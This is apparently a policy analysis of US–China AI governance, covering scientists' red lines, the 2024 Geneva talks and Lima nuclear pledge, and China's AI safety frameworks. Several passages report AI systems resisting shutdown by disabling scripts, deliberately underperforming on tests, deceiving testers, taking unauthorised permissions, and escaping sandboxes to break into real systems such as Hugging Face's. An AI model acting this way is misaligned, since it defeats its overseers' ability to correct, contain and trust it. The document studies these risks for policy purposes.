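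The effect of this approval requirement depends on what people must approve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents at a laboratory propose 5,000 changes to its code each week and that 20 engineers review them. At ten minutes per change, each engineer would spend about 42 hours a week reviewing. The laboratory would probably let another AI do most of this work, while the engineers approved the goals and the budget. It would then have crossed the line if people must approve every change, but not if approving the project is enough. The second reading allows almost any amount of automated research as long as a person started it. The signatories didn't choose between these readings.

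Human assistance raises a similar difficulty. As AI does more of the research, people assist less, and there may be no particular day when the line is crossed.

No model reached even the yellow line in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 test for "uncontrolled AI R&D", but that test measured whether a model behaved worse when told that nobody was monitoring it. Under attacks designed to get around its safety training, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers 13% of the time when told it was monitored and 35% when told it was not. Such results help developers decide whether to trust a model with AI research, but they provide little evidence about whether the model can improve itself.

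Liu and colleagues came closer in 2026, when they studied agents that change as they collect memories and tools. In one experiment, ten models reused their own unsafe tools in 24% to 56% of tests. Safety reminders helped some models, had no effect on others and made one worse.

In another experiment, the researchers let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some of the more capable agents rewrote the file that holds their own basic instructions. The researchers then gave one of the rewritten files to four models and tried to trick them with hidden commands. All four resisted the attacks slightly better than before. Qwen3 32B, for example, fell for 10 of 30 instead of 16. Liu and colleagues think this happened because safety was an unusually common topic on the network.

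If every change needs human approval, these agents arguably crossed a red line by becoming a little safer. The scientists can't have meant to forbid that. They were presumably worried about AI progress that moves too fast for people to follow. Britain's AISI is also concerned about AI that dramatically increases the rate of AI development, and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September 2026, includes a warning about a "self-accelerating trend", according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). A threshold based on speed would probably fit the danger better than one based on approval, but someone would have to measure the speed, and the laboratories hold most of the data.

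That is even harder across borders. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many people in the West underestimate how far along China is in automating AI research, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI agents from both countries did things outside their tests that nobody had asked for. In the first case, which Anthropic described in the spring and Air and colleagues call the Mythos incident, a model found and used real security flaws and got out of a sandbox, a sealed testing environment, but did not copy its weights. In July, according to Thorbecke, an OpenAI agent left the company's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In China, Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a cybersecurity test.

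None of these accounts describes a model replicating, so the incidents are not evidence that the line on copying has been crossed. In the replication tests, models could copy themselves and had permission to do so, but at Hugging Face an agent used a related skill without permission. The closest Beijing line is the one on autonomous cyberattacks, and whether the agent crossed it depends on whether the damage counts as "serious".

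Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their own incidents, while Thorbecke attributes the report about Kimi K3 to Frontier Security, an American firm. Chinese officials might reasonably be wary of an American company's finding about a Chinese product, and American officials can't tell how many Chinese incidents outsiders have missed.

Neither government ordered a slowdown. Trump rejected one in September, and Thorbecke criticises lawmakers in Washington for using China as an excuse for inaction. More than 400 scientists wanted hacking-capable models cut off from the internet by default (Kervin, 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*). Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, but it published the new framework, with its warning, in the same period. The two governments did agree to set up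 a channel for reporting AI incidents, though Thorbecke points out that this only helps after something has gone wrong.

Some Chinese companies became more careful. AI Safety in China reported in September that Zhipu AI was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and in October that Kimi had curbed cyber offence. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the Beijing statement, but no public evidence connects his signature to the staged release.

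Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, instead wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. If that view is common in China, an accident at an American laboratory may do little to slow Chinese companies down.

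## The official US–China talks of 2024: Geneva and nuclear command

Two months after the scientists signed their red lines in Beijing, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The officials in Geneva complained about each other and agreed on almost nothing, but neither side blamed the other in the Lima statement. This contrast makes 2024 a good year for examining whether governments' ability to agree on a danger depends on how it is described.

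### Geneva, 14 May 2024

Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Before the Geneva talks, an American official quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* said the discussion would focus on risk and safety and was not meant to produce "any particular deliverables". He added that the Americans would raise the Chinese military's growing interest in AI.

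Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces.

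Each government then published its own account. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) reports that the Americans raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but does not specify the misuse. The Chinese account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and recorded China's "stern stance" on American restrictions. In Geopolitechs's assessment, the talks produced "very limited consensus" and no material outcome.

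Washington described the danger as misuse by China, which is close to an adversary framing. Beijing's main complaint was about access to technology, not any danger from AI. Neither government's account mentions loss of control, red lines or systems that copy themselves, although the scientists had briefed senior Chinese officials on their list in March. The talks were private and the accounts are short, so these subjects may still have come up. There is no public sign that the scientists influenced either delegation.

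### Why no second round followed

In late August, Wang Yi, China's most senior foreign policy official, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, agreed to hold a second round of talks "at an appropriate time", according to *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). They set no date, and the second round had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

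American specialists disagree about who was at fault. McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at Biden's National Security Council, blames Beijing. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he says that Washington sent technical experts while China sent diplomats who complained about chips. He thinks China wants safety talks mainly as a way to get American technology. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, blames both governments. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast transcript, he calls the 2024 talks "shambolic" because they had not agreed on an agenda beforehand.

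Hass's explanation fits the evidence better. China's delegation included ministries that regulate and fund AI, not only diplomats. And Chhabra said in June that the talks were not a place to negotiate American technology controls, the subject China most wanted to discuss. A second round with the same two agendas would probably have gone the same way. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the first round had no significant results but says both sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

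### The Lima sentence

The two governments handled nuclear weapons separately. Before the Woodside summit, one expert told reporters that nuclear command was an ideal subject for agreement because "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" (Breaking Defense, *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023). But Biden left the summit without a pledge. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* reports that the two sides set up no formal discussions on the question, and that Sullivan was to keep talking to Wang Yi about it.

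Chhabra told a conference in June 2024 that Beijing did not accept the American position that autonomous systems should stay out of any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to The Washington Times (2024). The newspaper says China gave this answer in Geneva, but it does not quote Chhabra saying so. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* reports instead that the Geneva talks are not believed to have touched on the question. Either way, China had rejected the position by June and accepted it in November.

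According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents accepted "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and committed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The two governments issued no joint document. In *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the nuclear wording is the same, but it comes at the end of the paragraph on AI, and the sentence on military AI is missing. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that this placement may reflect Chinese reluctance. That reading looks weaker because the ministry's spokesperson issued *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) a few hours later, and it includes both points in nearly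 the American words.

Sullivan wrote in his 2026 essay that the negotiation took "more than a year", but said "nearly a year" in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*. He says the Chinese were suspicious of American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so agreeing would separate China from Russia. McGuire adds that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. Kurt Campbell, then deputy secretary of state, said in June 2024 that China was reluctant to discuss anything that might limit the growth of its nuclear arsenal, but might talk about AI. The Lima sentence doesn't limit the number of weapons, which probably made it easier for China to accept.

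### What the sentence leaves out

In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He called the sentence a basic principle to build on, and said he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would uphold it. The sentence has no provision for checking compliance, and Brookings' later article *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says it was not a formal agreement.

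The leaders' declaration also covers only one decision. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the whole system of sensors, computers, people and radio links through which a government detects an attack and sends orders to its forces. As RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out, the declaration did not deal with AI in the rest of that system. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) surveyed how China, India and the United States are bringing AI into their nuclear and related systems. Official positions were so unclear that it had to rely heavily on technical, media and industry reports.

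AI can influence a launch decision without making it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI warning system detects 99% of real missile attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. A president who knows only that the system is "99% accurate" might launch on a false alarm. That would be a disaster even though a human made the decision, as the Lima sentence requires.

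The sentence also doesn't cover AI used to find the other side's weapons. The Washington Times cites testimony to a congressional commission that AI could process enough sensor data to track mobile missiles on land and submarines at sea. A country that fears losing its missiles in a first strike has a reason to launch early, so this use of AI could make war more likely even if humans make every decision.

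### Is this about loss of control?

The Lima sentence limits what governments may delegate to machines, while the scientists use "loss of control" to mean machines doing things nobody delegated to them. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, that can launch nuclear missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead or unable to act. If it fired as designed, it would be doing what its builders intended, so the launch would not be a loss of control in the scientists' sense. The Washington Times says Russia reportedly still uses the system. That might help explain why Russia objected to similar wording, though Sullivan doesn't give Russia's reasons.

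Governments can keep the Lima promise by choosing not to automate the use of nuclear weapons. Most of the Beijing red lines can't be kept this way, because no official can decide that a model will never deceive its testers. The Lima sentence does not mention AI and would apply equally to a crude automatic trigger from the 1980s.

The Lima sentence does overlap somewhat with the scientists' red lines, however. An AI with authority to launch might misread its data, and nobody can call back a missile once it has fired, so keeping humans in charge of launches removes one way for an AI's mistake to kill millions of people. But this limits the consequences of unreliable AI without making AI easier to control, so the sentence is best read as weak evidence that either government shared the scientists' fear of losing control of AI.

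### The unofficial security talks

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track 2 dialogue among security experts on AI and national security since October 2019, before the scientists' dialogues began. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders and says the two sides met in neutral countries. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds and published three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from the Tsinghua centre.

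DefenseScoop (2024) reported that American and Chinese AI experts also met unofficially in Thailand around the time of the Geneva talks. That August, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, joined a video meeting with a group led by Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and former treasury secretary Larry Summers (CPIFA, *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully*, 2024).

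Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits its own dialogue with laying the groundwork for the Lima sentence over five years. The dates fit, and some American participants had worked in government and knew how officials think. But the United States had already committed to human control over nuclear decisions, so the experts had no need to persuade Washington. Nuclear command was also a common suggestion among American experts by 2023. Any influence the dialogue had must have been mainly in Beijing, and there is no public evidence of how the Chinese government changed its mind. Sullivan's essay calls Track 2 talks valuable in general but credits the Lima sentence to official negotiation.

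David Edelman, who takes part in the dialogue and used to work in the American government, makes a more modest claim for it in the 2026 podcast. He says officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues", but experts can explore ideas for them while the governments keep "total deniability". Terminology is a good example of what experts can work on, because two governments that both promise "human control" may mean different things by it.

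### The proposals of September 2026

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue suggested ways to go further. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Her reason, according to AsiaOne, was that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

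Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed explicit red lines against AI that, on its own, decides to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". These proposals go beyond the 2024 sentence.

| Event | Lima sentence, 2024 | Sisson's and Jiang's proposals, 2026 |
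|---|---|---|
| A government lets software order a nuclear launch | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An AI wrongly reports an attack and a leader orders a launch | Allowed | Depends on the definition of human control |
| An AI agent attacks a nuclear command network without orders | Not covered | Forbidden |
| An officer orders an AI to attack that network | Not covered | Allowed, since a human gave the order |

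The third row is a genuine case of loss of control, and a government could comply only by ensuring that its systems stay within their instructions. The fourth row shows that human control is a limited safeguard, because an attack on a nuclear command network could make the network's owner think a nuclear strike is coming, no matter who ordered the attack.

Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one side could quickly tell the other that an operation was accidental or still under investigation. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. AsiaOne cites a sceptic, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She says nobody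 in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. A hotline for events that unfold in minutes would need a Chinese official authorised to answer before then.

Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals, but the wording from Lima has lasted. The Chinese account of the September 2026 summit held that AI "must be kept under human control", a line that Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, traces to 2024. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear principle and extending it to other strategic weapons. But he calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems "unrealistic" and wants both sides to weigh AI's benefits, which suggests that even a Chinese supporter of the principle sees limits to how far it could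 go.

### Framing or cost?

Whether the two sides talked about a shared danger or treated each other as the problem doesn't seem enough to explain why Lima succeeded and Geneva failed. In Lima, Biden complained about Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure and defended export controls, and Xi said that containing China was "bound to fail", yet the leaders made a joint pledge at the same meeting. The Americans had also presented the Geneva talks as being about risk and safety, but the chip dispute still took over.

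The comparison is also unfair to the Geneva talks, because some of the difference in outcomes came from preparation. Officials in Geneva met to exchange views and had no text to approve, whereas Sullivan and Wang Yi had a year to work on one sentence.

A better explanation is that the Lima sentence required little of either country. The United States gave up nothing new, and a defence act for the 2025 fiscal year also calls for keeping a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. China kept its freedom to use AI for warning, targeting and communications. McGuire thinks nuclear launch is "likely a class of one", since he can't see the two countries willingly giving up the advantages of AI in any other military capability. Sisson and Jiang are in effect betting that he is wrong about cyberattacks on nuclear command.

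The promise required just as little of China when China rejected it, so its low demands can't explain the timing. Diplomatic incentives may have changed. Lima was Biden's last meeting with Xi as president, and both leaders may have wanted something to show for it. When a reporter there asked Sullivan what had changed since China refused to sign a similar text in Seoul a few months earlier, he wouldn't speculate about Beijing's reasons.

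Neutral wording probably did matter in a smaller way. Like the scientists' Beijing list, the Lima sentence names no country as the likely offender and applies equally to both. Xi would hardly have agreed to it otherwise. But drafters can word almost any promise neutrally, including a promise to stop training models above a certain level of ability, which would require both countries to give up a great deal. Neither government publicly asked the other for such a large concession in 2024.

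## Loss of control in Chinese government documents

When Xi Jinping agreed in Lima to human control over nuclear launches, he used language that Chinese officials had applied to AI for years. Evidence of the Beijing scientists' influence therefore has to come from more specific wording, the dates, and people who could have carried an idea into government.

### Human control before the red lines

China's 2017 national AI plan called for safe, reliable and controllable development. In September 2021, the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which Xue Lan chairs, published ethical norms under which people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and AI should always remain under human control. Xue signed the Beijing red lines in 2024, but his committee had asked for human control two years before the dialogues began.

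Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, about two weeks before the meeting at Ditchley Park. In it, China asked developers to keep AI under human control at all times and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. China also condemned technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for American export controls. The Initiative came before the scientists' statements, so it could not have drawn on them, and it doesn't mention AI copying itself or seeking power.

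In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, which set the direction of economic reform for the following years. In its decision, the committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. The call takes up half a sentence at the end of a passage on public safety that also covers disasters, food and medicines. The timing is consistent with influence from the scientists, but the wording is so general that almost anyone could have suggested it.

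### Framework 1.0 beside the Beijing list

The first specific wording on loss of control came on 9 September 2024 in the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). It was issued by National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The framework's official English version describes a risk of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", becoming self-aware, seeking external power and trying to seize control from humans. The Chinese version appears more tentative, since a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), translates it as a future that "could not be ruled out".

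| Beijing red line, March 2024 | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself without human approval and assistance | AI that replicates itself | No mention of approval or assistance |
| Improving itself without approval and assistance | Absent | |
| Unduly increasing its power | AI that seeks external power | No "unduly" |
| Helping people design weapons of mass destruction | AI that helps non-experts design and use such weapons | Missiles included |
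| Carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously | People using AI to automate attacks | A human attacker |
| Deceiving its designers or regulators | Absent | |

Both texts mention replication and power seeking, but the scientists wrote that no AI system should do these things, whereas TC260 wrote only that an AI might. Listing a risk does not set a red line, because it doesn't require anyone to act when a system gets close to that behavior.

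TC260 also gave loss of control a minor place, listing it last of 26 risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The only technical remedy the drafters assigned to it was emergency controls for AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. Those controls would not cover a model that escaped from a company's laboratory, which was the scientists' main worry.

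One of the governance measures is closer to what the scientists wanted. Like them, TC260 recommended registering systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems used in particular industries. Neither TC260 nor the scientists specified the threshold.

### Where the wording came from

The timing supports the idea that scientists influenced the Chinese government's position. Siddiqui and colleagues found little Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades control in the documents they collected in April 2024. Five months later, TC260 included both risks in an official framework. The Venice meeting can't have contributed, because it ended the day before the framework came out.

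TC260's drafters must have drawn on Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, or on something copied from it. The order defined the most dangerous models partly by whether they made it easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons of mass destruction, and TC260 used the same four verbs in the same sequence. Both texts go on to cyberattacks on "a wide range of potential targets" through the automatic discovery of vulnerabilities. TC260 left out the next item in Biden's list, AI that evades human control through deception.

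The loss-of-control sentence also has an American precedent. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that outside testers had examined whether the model could replicate itself and gather resources, which it discussed as a form of power seeking. TC260's list includes acquiring resources and self-awareness, but the Beijing list includes neither. TC260 also leaves out the phrase "without explicit human approval and assistance", which would have identified the Beijing statement as the source.

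It's also unclear who could have carried the idea to the framework's drafters. Xue Lan's committee belongs to the science ministry, whereas the framework came from a standards body under the CAC, and no Beijing signatory has a known link to the drafting of version 1.0. But the influence of the scientists and that of the American texts partly overlap. The dialogues were one way Western ideas about frontier AI reached Chinese insiders, and a drafter who had heard Yao or Fu Ying take replication seriously may have been readier to borrow an American sentence about it. The Beijing statement probably helped make the subject respectable, but there's no good evidence that it supplied the framework's text.

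### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

TC260 released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. It kept the overall structure and added a new scheme for grading risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. The Straits Times reports that the drafters now imagined an AI making a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. They also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

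The new version has a slightly stronger link to the dialogues. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had co-hosted the fourth dialogue that July, wrote a commentary on it for the CAC's website. China Daily reports that he called the new version a "major leap" in the logic of governance because the aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He listed the long-term survival of humanity as a bottom line, alongside national security and social stability. The commentary shows that the regulator trusted someone from the laboratory to interpret its policy, but since Wang was explaining a finished text, it doesn't show that the laboratory wrote the policy.

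Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026 in Jinan, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats loss of control only as a distant possibility. It lists part of it among the inherent risks of today's models, alongside made-up answers and weak safeguards. According to the framework, a model trying to finish a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

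A boxed passage gives examples of models that kept working after a shutdown instruction by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others deliberately performed worse once they detected a test. Still others broke out of isolation and into real systems to get a better score, which is roughly what OpenAI's agent did to Hugging Face that July. The document also describes agents that decide on their own to attack a computer system as a step towards a legitimate goal, whereas in version 1.0 the attacker was always a person.

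In the preface, they write that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it. So by 2026 Chinese guidance covered everything on the scientists' list in some form, including deception and self-improvement, which had been missing two years earlier.

That is a much better match than in 2024, but it's weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because several more direct sources were now available and a government could have written this text from news coverage. TC260 attributes its examples to industry reports, and the examples closely resemble published Western experiments and incidents. It takes its guiding principle, on raising awareness of risk and keeping AI safe and controllable, from Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

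The drafters still call innovation and development "the first priority", in the same sentence that promises to study shared guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. They again count foreign export controls as a safety risk. They concede that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers can't repair every copy, but they also criticise closed models because outsiders can't audit them. Most of the leading closed models are American, so the criticism applies to companies in both countries.

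### Guidance and binding rules

Companies do not have to follow the frameworks, but Longterm Wiki describes version 2.0 as a sign of likely future standards and regulations. According to the wiki, the group that wrote this version included the CAC, China's computer emergency response centre, Alibaba, Huawei and leading universities. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy through a committee with strong technical skills.

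In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued more practical guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines call on developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The phrase "operational loss of control" probably covers ordinary failures. In version 1.0, TC260 had already used "loss of control" for systems in finance or energy that break down because of misuse or an outside attack, which are failures that don't involve an AI escaping its makers' control.

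Binding Chinese AI regulation mostly covers matters other than loss of control. SCSP lists the CAC's main responsibilities as content rules, algorithm filings, security assessments and labels for synthetic media. Chinese developers worry less about a future capability threshold than about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, which could end their business. SCSP also mentions trial rules for ethics reviews of science and technology, which the science ministry issued jointly with other agencies, but these cover far more than AI.

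Still, the existing system would make it fairly easy for China to enforce a red line if its leaders wanted one. Companies have had to register algorithms since 2022. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told The Guardian that regulators turned their attention in 2026 from what AI says to what it does. An office that already checks a chatbot's answers about politics before release could also check whether an agent copies itself. It would need different staff and tests, but not a new legal system. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. A limit on dangerous abilities in that law would be much better evidence of official concern than a fourth framework.

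Chinese standards also fall short of the scientists' request in Venice for outside audits. The standards make third-party safety assessments optional for developers, according to The Straits Times.

### What Chinese institutions did

The scientists' clearest success may be the China AI Safety and Development Association, which made its international debut around the Paris summit of February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, who all signed the Beijing red lines, have been prominent in it, a far stronger overlap in people than any of the frameworks has. However, the Association grew out of concerns that some of these scientists held before the dialogues, so IDAIS doesn't deserve much of the credit.

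The Association is a network of existing institutions that represents China abroad. It doesn't license models or punish companies, and its international role may be shrinking. Geopolitechs expects the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, to replace the Association as China's main body for AI safety governance. In version 3.0, TC260 names the new organisation as a platform for international cooperation. If Geopolitechs is right, the Association, where the dialogue scientists are central, will give way to a body where diplomats probably matter more.

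Companies have mostly made voluntary promises. SCSP reports that Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the corporate safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. Others later joined a domestic pledge that the AI Industry Alliance of China coordinates, but Concordia AI found the disclosures made under it too generic. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. The tests might make DeepSeek's own decisions safer, but they can't reassure foreign governments that can't see the results.

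The companies also face strong pressure in the other direction. Under the government's "AI+" plan, more than 70% of the relevant devices and services should use AI agents and similar tools by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The red line on self-improvement was meant to slow this kind of work, even if human approval keeps Zhipu within the line.

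### "Anquan" and the question of whose control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. An English speaker who reads "AI safety" may think of a model that ignores its instructions, while a Chinese official may also have hackers, secrets and subversion in mind. TC260's translators used both English words. They called the first version a "safety" framework, but one section is headed "Safety and security risks" and includes threats to "ideological security". So the number of times Chinese officials promise AI *anquan* reveals very little about which risks worry them.

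The best evidence for the sceptics is an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's civilian intelligence service. He published it on 13 September 2026 in the CAC's own journal, a day before the release of version 3.0. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reproduces a long extract. Chen's six risks are, in order:

1. threats to political security
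2. more powerful cyberattacks
3. theft and leaks of secrets
4. countries that monopolise AI technology
5. strain on social governance
6. changes in warfare

None of the six headings is about an AI system escaping human control, and nearly all of the examples discussed here concern misuse or adversaries. Under the first heading, Chen accuses "hostile forces" of using fake videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours, and SCSP reports his warning that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could cause unrest. Under the second, he names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, but Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that he didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. Even his example of a badly secured AI agent concerns outsiders who could take over a user's device remotely.

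SCSP concludes that the main Chinese debate is between control and speed, whereas the American one is between safety and speed. The party-state worries most that the spread of AI will weaken the Party's command over information, data and social order. As a remedy, Chen proposes stronger Party leadership, tighter data governance and more Chinese technology, with no slowdown. SCSP also finds that the officials and scientists who worry about frontier risks have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries, and that published Chinese military doctrine shows little support for restraint. It then asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, Puel (2026) similarly argues that China's AI race can't be separated from the need to preserve the Party's control.

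This objection is right about priorities, but it matters less for the red lines than it first seems to. If a Chinese agent copied itself onto servers that nobody knew about, both its developer and the Party would lose control of it. A government preoccupied with its own control has strong reason to forbid this, perhaps more than a government that is used to companies acting without its permission. The Party could therefore support the red lines on replication and deception out of self-interest alone.

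The two meanings also differ in other cases. An AI that reliably censors or monitors people for the Party is under human control by the Party's definition, and a ban on loss of control wouldn't cover it. The two meanings also call for different proof. An American negotiator might expect "human control" to mean technical evidence that a model obeys its operators and can be shut down, while Beijing might offer evidence that officials supervise the company. Any agreement that used the phrase without defining it would allow both interpretations.

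### Evidence of concern about frontier AI

Some observers think the sceptics underrate the Chinese texts. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and read version 2.0 as a sign of growing concern over loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Researcher Gabriel Wagner, quoted by The News International, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Beijing and Dario Amodei, even though Beijing rejected Amodei's proposal to slow down. Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, finds reasons for stronger AI governance in Chen's essay too.

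The best argument on this side is that TC260 worries in version 3.0 about models that deliberately perform badly in tests. This is a technical concern that closely matches what the scientists were saying in Shanghai, and Party control of information doesn't explain it. TC260 also published it in Chinese for Chinese developers, which makes it less likely that the aim was only to impress foreigners.

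Writers in the Party's own press disagree about loss of control. In June 2026, the Party theory magazine 红旗文稿 published Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), which called AI a tool rather than another mind and attributed the fear of machines replacing humans to ignorance of the technology. A month later, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, ran 钟's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), roughly "Who should take the blame if AI goes out of control?" Writing under the name Zhong Yan, the author reported a growing view that loss of control is a real risk and no longer science fiction. The first expert Zhong cites on whether the risk is real is Hinton, who in Shanghai in 2025 put the chance of AI going completely out of control at 10% to 20%.

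This is the clearest published case of an IDAIS signatory's warning reaching a Party audience, although Zhong took it from a conference speech and doesn't mention the red lines. Zhong also answers the question in the title by blaming the United States, arguing that its market-led policy pays too little attention to safety and is very likely to let AI run off the rails. So loss of control isn't always neutral ground, because a writer can use one country's accident to argue against that country.

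Zeng Yi, who signed in Beijing, has had a more direct hearing. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, printed a conversation about superintelligence between him and one of its commentators, 彭 and 曾's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026). That July, evidently without official objection, he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has always existed. He added that people must never forget their responsibility to control it, according to *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) from the nationalist news site 观察者网.

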